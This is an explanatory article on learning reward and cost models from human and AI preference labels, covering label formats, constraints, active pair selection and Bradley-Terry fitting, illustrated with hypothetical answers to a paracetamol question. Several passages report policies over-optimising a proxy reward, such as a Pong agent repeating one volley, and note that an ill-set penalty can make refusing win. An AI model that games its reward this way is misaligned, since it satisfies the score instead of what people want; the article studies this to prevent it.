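# Learning reward functions from human and synthetic labels, and using them as constraints

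## What a learned reward model stands in for

A reward model is a learned function that assigns a number to a piece of an AI system's behaviour, such as a chatbot's answer, a few seconds of a robot's movement or a stretch of driving. Developers fit the function to judgements of examples by people or other models, then train a system to behave in ways that score highly. This technique belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards and shifts towards the actions that brought higher rewards. The rules of a board game supply the reward by determining who wins, but no such rules exist for answering a medical question or tidying a kitchen, so developers use the reward model's score instead.

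Developers learn a reward function because people can often recognise good behaviour that they cannot specify. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be a formula over its sensor readings, and it is not clear what that formula should be. A simple formula that roughly captures the task will often produce a robot that satisfies the formula without doing what people want. Measures in everyday use have the same problem. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) points out that BLEU, a standard automatic score for translations, is a poor proxy for translation quality, and that systems that optimise such scores directly produce degenerate output.

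A person could also demonstrate the task for the system to imitate, but this works less well for a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human one, which few people could steer. Reward learning relies on the fact that judging a task takes less skill than doing it. Leike and colleagues explicitly assumed that machine learning can learn people's intentions from data accurately enough, and that for many tasks evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They noted that the second assumption may not hold for yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer may be no easier than finding it unless the user also asks for an explanation.

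### The terms and the training loop

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) introduces the terms *policy* and *reward* with the example of a thermostat that has to learn to hold a room at 70°F. The policy is the rule that decides, at each temperature, whether to turn the heater on; in general, a policy gives each possible action a probability. The reward, which anyone could write in one line, is one point whenever the temperature is within two degrees of the target. At first the heater switches on and off at random, and over many trials the policy shifts towards the actions that earned points.

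Now take a user who asks a chatbot how much paracetamol to take for a headache, and four possible answers:

- Answer A is detailed and correct.
- Answer B is short and correct.
- Answer C is as detailed as A and just as confident, but names a dose above the daily limit.
- Answer D refuses to help.

Here the policy is the language model, and its action is a whole response. A *label* is one judgement used as training data, such as "A is better than B" or "C is unsafe". A synthetic label is one made by a model or a program. The *reward model* is the function that developers fit to the labels, and its output is a *proxy reward*, the number that training pushes up. The *true objective* is what people really want from the system, and it appears nowhere in the computation. In this case, they want the headache to go away and the user to come to no harm.

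The loop runs as follows.

1. Developers give the current policy a prompt and draw several responses from it.
2. A labeller reads the responses and records which is better, or ranks them all.
3. A fitting procedure adjusts the reward model until its scores reproduce the labels as closely as possible. The usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a labeller prefers the higher-scoring response.
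4. A reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The reward model, and no person, scores the responses at this stage.

Developers can then return to the first step with the changed policy.

Developers train the policy on a reward model's scores, rather than directly on a person's, partly to save money. Reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and paying a person to score all of it would be too expensive. Christiano and colleagues collected feedback on less than 1% of their system's interactions. Separating the reward model from the policy also makes faults easier to locate. Leike and colleagues described this as splitting the "What?" (what the system should achieve) from the "How?" (how it achieves it). If a trained chatbot gives a bad answer, developers can check whether the reward model scored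 that answer highly or whether the policy failed to find answers that scored better.

Returning to the first step is important. When Christiano and colleagues instead gathered all their labels at the beginning of training, their system for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same volley over and over. The labels described a beginner's play, so the reward model captured only part of the real reward, and the policy maximised that part. This is an early case of over-optimisation, in which a higher proxy reward brings a lower true one.

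### Where the method comes from

Researchers had trained systems on human ratings before 2017, mostly on small problems. Christiano and colleagues scaled the idea up to deep neural networks. They gave contractors a one- or two-sentence description of the task and showed them pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. The contractors picked the better clip in each pair, taking three to five seconds per choice. With 700 comparisons, simulated robots performed nearly as well as robots trained on the real reward. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. Christiano and colleagues also taught a simulated hopping robot to do backflips, for which they had no reward formula, using 900 comparisons that they made themselves in under an hour.

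*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the loop to GPT-3, OpenAI's general-purpose language model. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate, then ranked four to nine responses to each prompt to provide data for the reward model. Labellers preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter version of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to that of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI later said it had trained ChatGPT with the same methods, apart from slight differences in data collection.

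Developers no longer rely only on learned rewards. Lambert describes the learned reward in 2026 as one component of a longer process. Another component is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether a mathematical answer is right or whether code runs as it should. Developers don't need a model of anyone's preferences for this. Some recipes use both methods. The last training stage of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, combined checkable problems with reward models for general preferences. The learned score remains useful where no checker exists, which is mostly the case for advice about a headache.

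The score also stands in for something narrower than the phrase "human preferences" suggests. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their reward model reflected the choices of a small group of contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time. It reflected the instructions that OpenAI's researchers had written for those contractors, and the prompts that OpenAI's customers sent. The contractors had not written the prompts and could not see where an answer would be used, so they may have understood a request differently from the person who sent it.

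### What one score for "better" hides

Suppose nine in ten labellers prefer answer A to B, a terse answer, because A is more complete, and nine in ten prefer A to C because they noticed that C recommends an overdose. Both results enter the data in the same form. The fitted gap between two scores depends on how often labellers choose one answer over the other, not on how serious the fault is. On these comparisons alone, B and C therefore receive the same score. Comparing B with C directly could separate their scores, but some labellers would reward C for its detail.

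A labeller who does not know the daily limit does more damage. A and C look alike to them in length, tone and apparent care, so the reward model learns to score the two alike. Judging C takes the same knowledge as answering correctly, so the assumption that judging is easier than doing fails here. Ouyang and colleagues generally told labellers to skip items that called for expertise they lacked, but this protects against C only if the labeller realises that there is something to look up.

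The difficulty remains when labellers are asked to weigh several qualities at once. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the usual practice with a reward model that ranks two responses for honesty, harmlessness and helpfulness together and selects the less harmful one. The choice is sensible, but a single ranking does not show how much more helpful the other response would have needed to be to reverse it.

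Ouyang and colleagues did record the qualities separately for evaluation: an overall rating from 1 to 7, and yes-or-no flags that included "gives harmful advice". In training they put helpfulness to the user first, but in the final evaluation they asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. They thought the models' greatest limitation was perhaps that, in most cases, they followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm. When told to be maximally biased, InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size.

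### Objective and constraint

A learned score can serve as an objective, which training always tries to increase, or as a constraint, which only has to stay within a limit. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car, whose energy use before the next charging station must stay below what the battery holds. Arriving with extra charge does not satisfy the constraint any better.

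The standard formalism, the constrained Markov decision process, keeps two functions apart. One sets the objective and the other restricts what policies may do, in the summary of the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020). Write $J_R(\pi)$ for the total reward that a policy $\pi$ earns on average, $J_C(\pi)$ for the total cost that it runs up on average, and $\kappa$ for the limit. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a policy feasible if its average cost stays within the limit, and the problem is to find the feasible policy with the highest average reward:

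$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max\,\{\, J_R(\pi) : J_C(\pi) \le \kappa \,\}.$$

A policy whose expected cost exceeds $\kappa$ is out of the running, however much reward it collects.

A single score might work if it gives harm enough weight. In a hypothetical example, each answer's score is a quality rating from 1 to 7, minus a penalty $w$ if the answer is harmful.

| Answer | Rating | Harmful | Score, w = 0.5 | Score, w = 2 | Score, w = 5 |
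|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, detailed and correct | 6 | no | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| B, short and correct | 5 | no | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C, detailed, dose too high | 6 | yes | 5.5 | 4 | 1 |
| D, refusal | 2 | no | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With the smallest penalty, the overdose beats the short correct answer. With the middle one, it still beats a refusal, so a policy that cannot produce the right dose scores higher by guessing than by refusing. Only the largest penalty puts C last. But a penalty can also be too large, because in practice the harm column holds an estimate. Suppose A and B each receive a 10% estimated chance of harm because they mention doses, and D receives none. With a penalty of 50 times that chance, A drops to 1, B drops to 0 and the refusal wins. A constraint that admits any answer with an estimated chance of harm below 20% would instead admit A, B and D, and exclude C if its estimate is high enough.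 A would then win because it has the highest rating of the admitted answers. Somebody still has to set the limit, and at 5% only the refusal would be admitted, but that choice concerns only how much harm to accept, whereas setting $w$ means deciding how much detail justifies a given amount of harm.

Researchers disagree about how much this helps. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) argues for constraints because a penalty that is too heavy keeps a system from exploring, one that is too light leads to hazardous behaviour, and the right balance can be extremely hard to find. *ROSARL* (2023) argues that designers should look for a better reward instead, because a cost function can be as hard to specify as a reward and generous limits allow frequent violations in practice.

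Whether a penalty in the reward can replace a constraint depends on the kind of limit. If a system must never enter some state and has a way to avoid it, a large enough penalty expresses the requirement. But a fixed penalty can fail to express a budget. Suppose one action earns 1 point at a cost of 1, another earns nothing at no cost, and the average cost may not exceed one half. The best permitted policy takes each action half the time. If the penalty per unit of cost is below 1, the highest-scoring policy always takes the first action and breaks the limit. If it is above 1, the highest-scoring policy always takes the second and earns nothing. At exactly 1, every mixture scores the same, so no fixed penalty singles out the right policy. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) shows more generally that a class of goals that includes constrained problems has no equivalent in a single reward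 function that stays the same over time.

The paracetamol question needs a limit on every answer, because a limit on the average would allow an occasional overdose among many safe replies. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes such instantaneous constraints from cumulative ones like the car's battery. It also distinguishes explicit constraints, which a formula can check, from implicit ones, which have no accurate formula and require developers to learn a function. Battery charge is explicit, but "contains no dangerous medical advice", applied to free text about any medicine and any patient, is implicit, so the limit needs a learned score of its own, called a cost model. The cost model depends on labels as much as the reward model does, so if the labellers overlook the dose in C, C will pass the limit.

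## Collecting labels from people and from models

Before fitting a reward or cost model, a team has to choose what to ask the labeller, which responses to show, and whether the labeller is a person or another model. These choices limit what the fitted score can represent.

### What to ask the labeller

The table shows how a labeller who knows the daily limit for paracetamol might use six common formats to judge the four earlier answers. Answer A was detailed and correct, B was short and correct, C was detailed but included an overdose, and D was a refusal.

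| Format | A possible label | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | A is better than C | Whether either answer is acceptable |
| Ranking | A, B, D, C | How far apart the answers are, and where acceptable ones end |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | A 5, B 4, D 2, C 1 | Whether another labeller means the same by a 4 |
| Yes/no flag | C unsafe, the others safe | Which of the safe answers is best |
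| Label on each step | C goes wrong at the sentence that gives the dose | How useful the answer is as a whole |
| Label on each quality | C clear but harmful, D harmless but unhelpful | How much clarity would make up for how much harm |

Comparisons are the usual choice for language models, partly because labellers don't need a shared scale. A strict labeller and a lenient one can still agree that A is better than B. Lambert describes the most common version as a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle. An eight-point scale has no tie, so labellers must choose. In early work, Anthropic used eight points but trained the reward model only on which response won, not on how strongly labellers preferred it.

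Comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score changes none of the predicted choices, so a comparison can't show whether the winner is good enough. When all the answers to a prompt are dangerous, the labeller still picks a winner. The scores can still serve as a training objective, because training depends only on which answers are better. Using them as a constraint also requires knowing the score at which an answer becomes acceptable, which comparisons don't provide.

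A rating records how good a response is on its own, and the labeller has to read only one response at a time. Developers can also turn ratings into comparisons. UltraFeedback, a widely used set of model-made labels, pairs the highest-rated response to each prompt with a random lower-rated one. But ratings work only if labellers use the scale in the same way. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used both people and models as labellers, and chose comparisons because they thought it impractical to hold both to one standard.

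A yes/no flag takes the least effort to give, and some chatbots collect it from users through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Unlike a comparison, it separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones, but it doesn't rank the answers within each group. For example, an answer that recommends a slightly high dose gets the same label as one that recommends a lethal dose.

Yes/no labels can work better than comparisons when a task has a clear boundary. In *Instructions are all you need*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) studied whether answers meet the requirements in a prompt, such as a particular tone or audience. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one on yes/no labels for each requirement and one on comparisons, and checked both against human rankings of 100 groups of answers, half for prompts with five requirements and half for prompts with four. With five requirements, the yes/no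 model came closer to the human order, with a Kendall's tau of 61 against 49 (100 means an identical order). With four, the gap was smaller, at 63 against 59.

Labels on each step suit worked solutions. Suppose an answer calculates a child's dose from the child's weight, using the right method but multiplying incorrectly. Step labels show where the answer failed, whereas a single label only marks the whole answer as wrong. The labeller has to follow every line, so longer solutions take more work to label. Labellers also need instructions on how to mark a correct calculation that starts from an earlier wrong number. Lambert mentions even finer labels, on single tokens (the word fragments that a language model writes), which carry more information but are more complicated to collect.

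Asking labelers to judge each quality separately takes more questions than asking for one overall judgment, but it preserves information about each quality that an overall judgment would combine. Safe RLHF relies on these separate labels to fit a reward model and a separate cost model.

### Why a ranking is worth less than its pairs

A ranking of $k$ answers contains $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons, because each answer is compared with $k-1$ others and $k(k-1)$ counts every pair twice. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine answers per prompt, which yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons. The labeller reads each answer once and then sorts them, so each comparison takes very little effort.

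These comparisons are not independent, though. Once the labeller has ranked A over B and B over C, A over C follows and adds no information. Six independent comparisons could come out in $2^6 = 64$ ways, but four answers have only $4! = 24$ orders. The other 40 patterns contain a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no ranking can produce.

Mistakes spread in the same way. A labeller who misses the overdose and moves C from last place to first reverses all three comparisons that involve C. A fitting procedure that treats these comparisons as independent counts one mistake three times. Ouyang and colleagues found that when they shuffled the comparisons into one dataset, their reward model overfitted (learned the quirks of its training data) after a single pass, so they processed all the comparisons from a prompt together. For the same reason, a team that sets labels aside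 for testing should set aside whole prompts. Otherwise the test will contain comparisons that the training data already implies.

### Which responses to show

Labeling the current policy's own responses makes sense because the reward model will have to score them, but human labels arrive slowly and the policy keeps changing in the meantime. Lambert describes a typical small contract with a data vendor, worth about $500,000, which delivers weekly batches over six weeks. Teams usually discard more of the early batches because they are still revising the instructions, and by the last weeks they may be paying for labels on a model they no longer trust. He thinks developers probably spend millions of dollars on comparisons they never use in a final model.

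Responses from other models cover a wider range of quality than the policy's own. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) drew answers from 30 openly available models in 12 families. However, the reward model may learn to tell a weak model's style from a strong one's, a difference that may never arise among the policy's responses.

Random samples contain few examples of rare faults, whether people or models label them. If one answer in a thousand names a dangerous dose, a random sample of 10,000 answers will contain about ten. Teams therefore also probe for the fault with prompts written to draw it out. This data needs ordinary examples alongside it. Liu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of nearly 40 public datasets and averaged each model's scores on seven benchmarks, which test whether a reward model picks the better response. The model trained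 on harmlessness comparisons and adversarial conversations scored lowest, at 44.8, against 69.4 for the best model. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the subject matter from that of poor labels, so it doesn't show that probing caused the low score.

### Picking informative pairs

Active selection uses the current reward model to choose which pairs to label. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a labeller prefers a response whose score is higher by $\Delta$ with probability $s(\Delta) = 1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$. When $\Delta$ is large, the label is predictable and adds little information. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) therefore recommends labelling pairs with nearly equal scores, where the result is hardest to predict.

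Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, instead favour moderate gaps. Their criterion is Fisher information, a measure of how much an observation narrows down an unknown parameter. In the simplest case the score is one feature of the response times an unknown weight. If the true weight is 1 and two responses differ by $d$ in that feature, a comparison between them carries information

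$$I(d) = d^2\, s(d)\,\bigl(1 - s(d)\bigr).$$

At $d = 0.1$ the labeller is almost equally likely to pick either response, but the information about the weight is only 0.0025 because the responses barely differ. The information peaks at about 0.44 near $d = 2.4$, where the labeller picks the higher-scoring response 92% of the time, and falls to 0.02 at $d = 8$. Shen and colleagues also spread their comparisons across different kinds of response, and found that comparing responses to different prompts made labelling considerably more efficient.

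Melikidze and colleagues go further and look for the widest gaps. Their procedure works in batches:

1. Each of the 30 models answers the prompt.
2. A group of small neural networks scores every answer. The average is the estimated score $r$, and the spread $\sigma$ shows how uncertain it is.
3. A selection rule picks two answers. One of their rules, DeltaUCB, takes the pair with the largest gap in the most favourable case, scoring one answer at $r + \beta\sigma$ and the other at $r - \beta\sigma$, where $\beta$ sets how much the uncertainty counts.
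4. A large language model labels the pair.
5. The developers retrain the scoring networks on all the labels so far.

This rule and a randomised variant needed as little as one-sixth of the labelled data to match or beat earlier methods. They also beat a rule that chose the most uncertain pair regardless of quality. They required labels on two answers per prompt, whereas a judge had to label all 30 to find the best and worst directly.

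The disagreement over gap size is partly about what the labels are for. Melikidze and colleagues also trained policies directly on their pairs, and pairing a good answer with a clearly worse one is useful for that training. Pairs with wide gaps are also harder to mislabel. Liu and colleagues found many public pairs in which both responses asked the user for clarification and differed only in phrasing, and their annotators discarded pairs they could not decide. The theoretical case for near-ties depends on the labeller judging them at least slightly better than chance. For a cost model, however, the close cases determine where the limit falls, so a team that labels only pairs with wide gaps may leave that limit unclear. Melikidze and colleagues also used a model as the labeller and did not repeat the comparison with people.

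Active selection can do worse than picking pairs at random. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared the two on 12 simulated control tasks. Its active method did much worse on two of them, one with a pen and one in a large maze, which pulled down its average over all 12. In the main experiments, the labels came from a program that always chose the behaviour with the higher true reward. The paper suggests that crowd workers' labels may mix several conflicting preferences that the tested algorithms struggle to capture, and it leaves the case of many labellers to future work.

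### Asking a model to judge

Human labels are slow to collect, even when they are cheap. Liu and colleagues used fewer than 20 annotators, who produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week. Each pair took between ten seconds and five minutes to label and cost $0.10 to $0.70. At that rate, collecting 100,000 labels takes about nine months.

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, used a model in place of some human labellers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes two stages. In the first, a model trained only to be helpful answers prompts, criticises its answers against a list of written principles (the constitution) and revises them. In the second, the model writes two responses to a prompt, and an AI evaluator picks the better one. These choices serve as labels for a reward model. Zhong and colleagues note that the reward model learned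 from AI labels for harmlessness but still used human labels for helpfulness.

Labeling with an AI evaluator replaces the probability that a person prefers one response, $P_{\text{human}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$, with the probability that the evaluator does, $P_{\text{AI}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as any difference between the two, so an evaluator can be biased even when it agrees with the majority of people. If 90% of people prefer A to B and the evaluator picks A 60% of the time, both favor A, but a reward model fitted to the evaluator's labels will put the scores of A and B too close together. Collecting more AI labels does not correct this, because it only makes the estimate of the evaluator's preference more precise.

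An evaluator can also report its confidence as probabilities, such as 80% for A and 20% for B. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that developers can train on these probabilities directly, which carry more information than the label "A" alone. But the 80% is the evaluator's confidence, which may not match the share of people who would choose A.

### When AI labels match human ones

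By 2024, researchers had found that policies trained on AI labels could match those trained on human labels in summarising and dialogue. Later work measured how often individual AI and human labels agree, which depends heavily on how developers ask for the labels.

*Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) tested two ways for models to judge responses, scoring each one alone and comparing two directly, on 1,000 test examples with human preferences for each of three tasks. It ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results to cancel any bias towards the first or second position. With Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, separate scores agreed with the human choice 79% of the time on summaries, 74% on helpfulness and 82% on harmlessness. Direct comparisons by the same model agreed 73%, 68% and 60% of the time, so the gap was largest on harmlessness. The format that suits people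 may therefore not suit a model. The contractors of Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another about 73% of the time, though on different data.

Liu and colleagues separated objective questions, such as whether code runs, from subjective ones. They relabelled their human-verified pairs using four methods and counted how often each method's labels matched the original ones.

| Labelling method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
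|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

The table shows that models without guidance did worst, and that they fell further behind people on subjective questions. The last row does not show that models judge better than people. The people who gave the original labels could use search engines and AI assistants, so the second row mostly measures how much a person's verdict changes without those tools. The last row's examples also came from the same collection of human labels that served as the answer key, which favours that method.

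A comparison by Liu and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They pooled the verdicts of all their labelling models and compared them with their best reward model. The pooled verdicts scored higher on two benchmarks where correctness can be checked (90% to 87%, and 88% to 83%) but lower, 76% to 80%, on a benchmark of real users' choices between chatbot answers. This fits the view in *Foundations of Large Language Models* that AI feedback suits well-defined tasks and human feedback suits subtle or subjective ones.

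Answer C belongs to the first kind. A model that can search for the daily limit may judge it better than a contractor who doesn't know the limit exists. Liu and colleagues also found that models with tools were more efficient and usually cheaper than people at judging mathematics, code and specialist facts. Most of the model judges in these comparisons date from 2024 and 2025, and Liu and colleagues could not afford to run the newest reasoning models over their whole dataset, so the figures may understate what current models can do.

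### Labels without a judge

Developers can sometimes infer the label from how the responses were generated. Melikidze and colleagues tested a method that compares answers from two models in the same family, with 0.6 billion and 32 billion parameters, and always labels the larger model's answer as better. Labelling this way is free, but in their experiments the method worked well only with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. In an example from Lambert, a model writes two poems about a goldfish, one with the instruction to start every sentence with the letter g and one without. The first poem becomes the preferred response to the prompt that includes the instruction, and the second becomes the rejected response.

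Ren and colleagues used this idea to label soft constraints, which are requirements, such as style or role, that a program cannot check. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o add up to five requirements to each of 3,000 instructions, then built up each prompt one requirement at a time. Let $o_k$ be the response to the prompt with the first $k$ requirements, and $c_k$ the newest requirement. They labelled $o_k$ "satisfies $c_k$" and $o_{k-1}$, which was written before $c_k$ was added, "does not satisfy $c_k$".

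In one example, the prompt is about a quarrel between two characters, and the new requirement is a time limit on the events. The response written with the requirement spreads the quarrel over a week, from Monday's rumour to the end of the friendship, while the one written without it gives no dates. No person or model has to read either response to label them.

Ren and colleagues tested these pseudo-labels in two ways. First, three computer science students ranked 50 groups of five responses by how well they met all the requirements. Their order almost matched the one the method assumed, with a Kendall's tau of 94. Second, the team labelled the training data by hand and fitted another reward model to those labels. On a held-out tenth of the data, this model was 86.1% accurate, compared with 85.3% for the model fitted to pseudo-labels.

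The ranking test shows that responses written under more requirements meet more of them, but it does not check each label, in particular whether a response written without a requirement really breaks it. For a safety requirement such as "contains no dangerous medical advice", most responses written without the requirement are harmless anyway, yet the method would label them as violations. The method is better suited to requirements that a response is unlikely to meet by accident. Ren and colleagues describe it as free of external supervision, but this applies only to the responses and labels, since GPT-4o wrote the requirements.

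### Combining people and models

Mixed pipelines use human labels where AI labels are most likely to be wrong. *RLTHF* (2025) starts with AI labels and uses a reward model's scores to choose which ones people correct. On two datasets, policies trained on the resulting labels had a higher win rate than policies trained on a fully human-labelled set, even though they used only 6–7% as many human labels. Using the same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs gave worse results. *RLTHF* attributes its higher win rate to filtering out noisy labels, which suggests that errors in the full human set made the policies trained on it worse.

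Liu and colleagues built a much larger pipeline, gathering 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources and keeping 26 million. Over 99% of the pairs contained text written by language models. The raw data was poor. A reward model trained on all the popular public datasets averaged 68.9 on the seven benchmarks, slightly below the 69.4 for a model trained on only the best dataset.

The first stage covered about a million pairs in eight rounds, each of which went as follows.

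1. A language model wrote notes on each pair: the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what the user would want, and a guideline for judging.
2. People labelled some of the pairs with the help of these notes, which they could correct. They could consult search engines and AI assistants, but had to make the final decision themselves. Liu and colleagues call these labels gold.
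3. The developers trained a reward model on labels made by language models, called silver, and tested it on the gold ones.
4. For each gold pair, a program retrieved similar unverified pairs. It took eight if the reward model had chosen wrongly, and $\lceil 8(1-p) \rceil$ if it had chosen correctly with probability $p$. A correct choice at 60% therefore brought in four new pairs, and one at 90% only one.
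5. Several language models labelled the new pairs after reading up to eight similar gold examples. The program combined repeated verdicts from each model, then combined the models.

The second stage processed the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human annotators. Language models judged only the pairs whose existing label disagreed with the best reward model from the first stage. A filter then removed any pair whose label disagreed with a second reward model, trained only on gold labels. To be kept, a pair's label also had to match either the language models' judgement or the best reward model's.

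A reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on the 26 million pairs, averaged 85.8 on the seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model, which was almost nine times as large, averaged 73.8. Most labels in these benchmarks come from models or automatic checks, so Liu and colleagues also tested the new model on human judgements they had held out. It agreed with people 81% of the time, compared with 74% for GPT-4o.

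Ablations, which remove one part of a system at a time, show where the gain came from. On an early version with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the initial model, while 290,000 curated pairs were enough to beat the previous best. In the first round, filtering by language models alone raised the average by 0.1 points, which may be noise, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar gold examples added 0.9 points to their result.

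In a further experiment, labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the reward model by 0.4 points. The improvement rose to 1.1 points when people also had the notes, and to 3.2 when they could also use search engines and AI assistants. Much of the benefit of human labels therefore depended on what people could look up, including from other models. These tests covered only one round because repeating the whole pipeline was impractical. Over all eight rounds of the first stage, the version with human guidance reached 79.0, while a version without any reached 74.2.

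The 14 million rejected pairs were also useful. When the developers reversed the labels of rejected pairs and added them to the training data, the average rose from 85.8 to 88.6. In a sample, people agreed with 86% of the labels that the second stage kept and 92% of those it reversed. Liu and colleagues did not check the reversed pairs more thoroughly, and they warn that some may reflect unusual judgements.

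They also suggest how to divide a budget, using illustrative prices of 50 cents for a gold label, 5 cents for a guided AI label and 1 cent for a filtered pair in the second stage. At those prices, $50,000 buys 50,000 gold labels plus either 500,000 guided AI labels or 2.5 million filtered pairs. Their example includes both, which would exceed the budget.

Annotators made the gold labels by choosing the response that met a guideline, which a model had drafted and a person had checked, rather than the response they liked better. Liu and colleagues say that using the guideline made the labels more consistent but may have left out the preferences of minorities.

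## Fitting a reward model to the labels

Fitting a reward model means finding scores that make the collected labels as probable as possible. Suppose labellers compared the four paracetamol answers for helpfulness alone, without checking the doses, and the fitted model scores A at 2.0, B at 1.0, C at 2.5 and D at −1.0. C, the answer with the overdose, scores highest because these labellers slightly preferred how it read.

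### From choices to scores

The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a positive strength $p$. A labeller prefers A to B with a probability equal to A's share of their combined strength, $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$. Writing each strength as $p = e^{r}$ lets the score $r$ take any value, and dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_A}$ leaves only the gap between the scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}} = s(r_A-r_B).$$

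The function $s$ is the sigmoid, the S-shaped curve used earlier to pick informative pairs.

Developers then choose the scores by maximum likelihood. The probability of a whole set of labels is the product of the probabilities of the individual labels, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Write $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the rejected one. The loss on one label is

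$$L = -\log s(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l),$$

and training minimises its average over the dataset. For the helpfulness scores above, the formulas give these values:

| Comparison | Gap | Predicted probability | Loss if the labeller agrees | Loss if the labeller disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| C over A | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| B over D | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 2.13 |

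The gradient shows what a label does to the two scores:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_w} = -\bigl(1-s(\Delta)\bigr), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial r_l} = 1-s(\Delta).$$

Gradient descent raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's by the same amount, which is proportional to the probability the model had given to the opposite choice. Suppose a labeller who knows the daily limit now prefers A to C. The model had given this choice a probability of 0.38, so both scores move by 0.62 times the step size. With a step size of 0.1, A rises to 2.06 and C falls to 2.44. A label for B over D, to which the model already gave a high probability, moves those two scores by only 0.01. Mistaken labels also tend to have a low probability under the model, so they have a large effect too.

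If many labellers compare the same pair, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the share $q$ who chose the winner, which happens at a reward gap of $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. The gap is 2.2 for a 90% majority and 4.6 for a 99% majority. A unanimous vote has no best gap, because widening it always lowers the loss. Developers usually make only one pass through the data, which Lambert describes as the common way to avoid overfitting.

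The model also assumes that odds multiply, which determines the odds for pairs that nobody compared. A beats B at odds of 2.7 to 1 and B beats D at 7.4 to 1, so under this assumption A must beat D at 20 to 1.

### What the comparisons leave open

Adding a constant $c$ to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, because $(r_A+c)-(r_B+c)=r_A-r_B$. The constant can differ between prompts, since labellers only compare answers to the same prompt. A score of 2.0 for an answer about headaches therefore need not mean the same thing as a 2.0 for one about tax. *ResponseRank* (2025) states the classical result that, for a fixed set of items, comparisons determine the scores up to an additive constant if they connect the items strongly enough, meaning that a chain of wins leads from every item to every other.

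This matters when a developer uses the score as a limit. Suppose the developer accepts every answer that scores above zero. With the original scores, this rule admits A, B and C and excludes the refusal. If the developer subtracts 2.2 from all four scores, they fit the labels equally well, but the rule now admits only C, the overdose. A limit on what is acceptable, such as a cost model's, therefore needs another kind of label to set its zero point.

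The missing constant does not matter when the only goal of training is to increase the score. For example, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts their average score from each response's score, and divides the result by the spread of the scores. A constant added to every score cancels out in the subtraction.

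Researchers differ on how accurate the gaps between rewards need to be. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a learned reward only has to put responses in the same order as the true one, so developers can use methods that predict choices well without producing reliable probabilities. Correct ordering is enough for best-of-N, which returns the highest-scoring response no matter how large its lead. For reinforcement learning, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, add the requirement that the difference between two rewards be proportional to the difference in quality, because the reward difference determines how strongly training favours one response over the other.

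### Comparing stretches of behaviour

In control tasks, labellers compare clips of movement, but the policy needs a reward at every step. The usual solution is to let the reward model score each step and to put the sums into the same formula. Let $z_t$ stand for the situation and action at step $t$ of one clip, and $z'_t$ for those of the other:

$$P(\text{first} \succ \text{second}) = s\Bigl(\sum_t r(z_t) - \sum_t r(z'_t)\Bigr).$$

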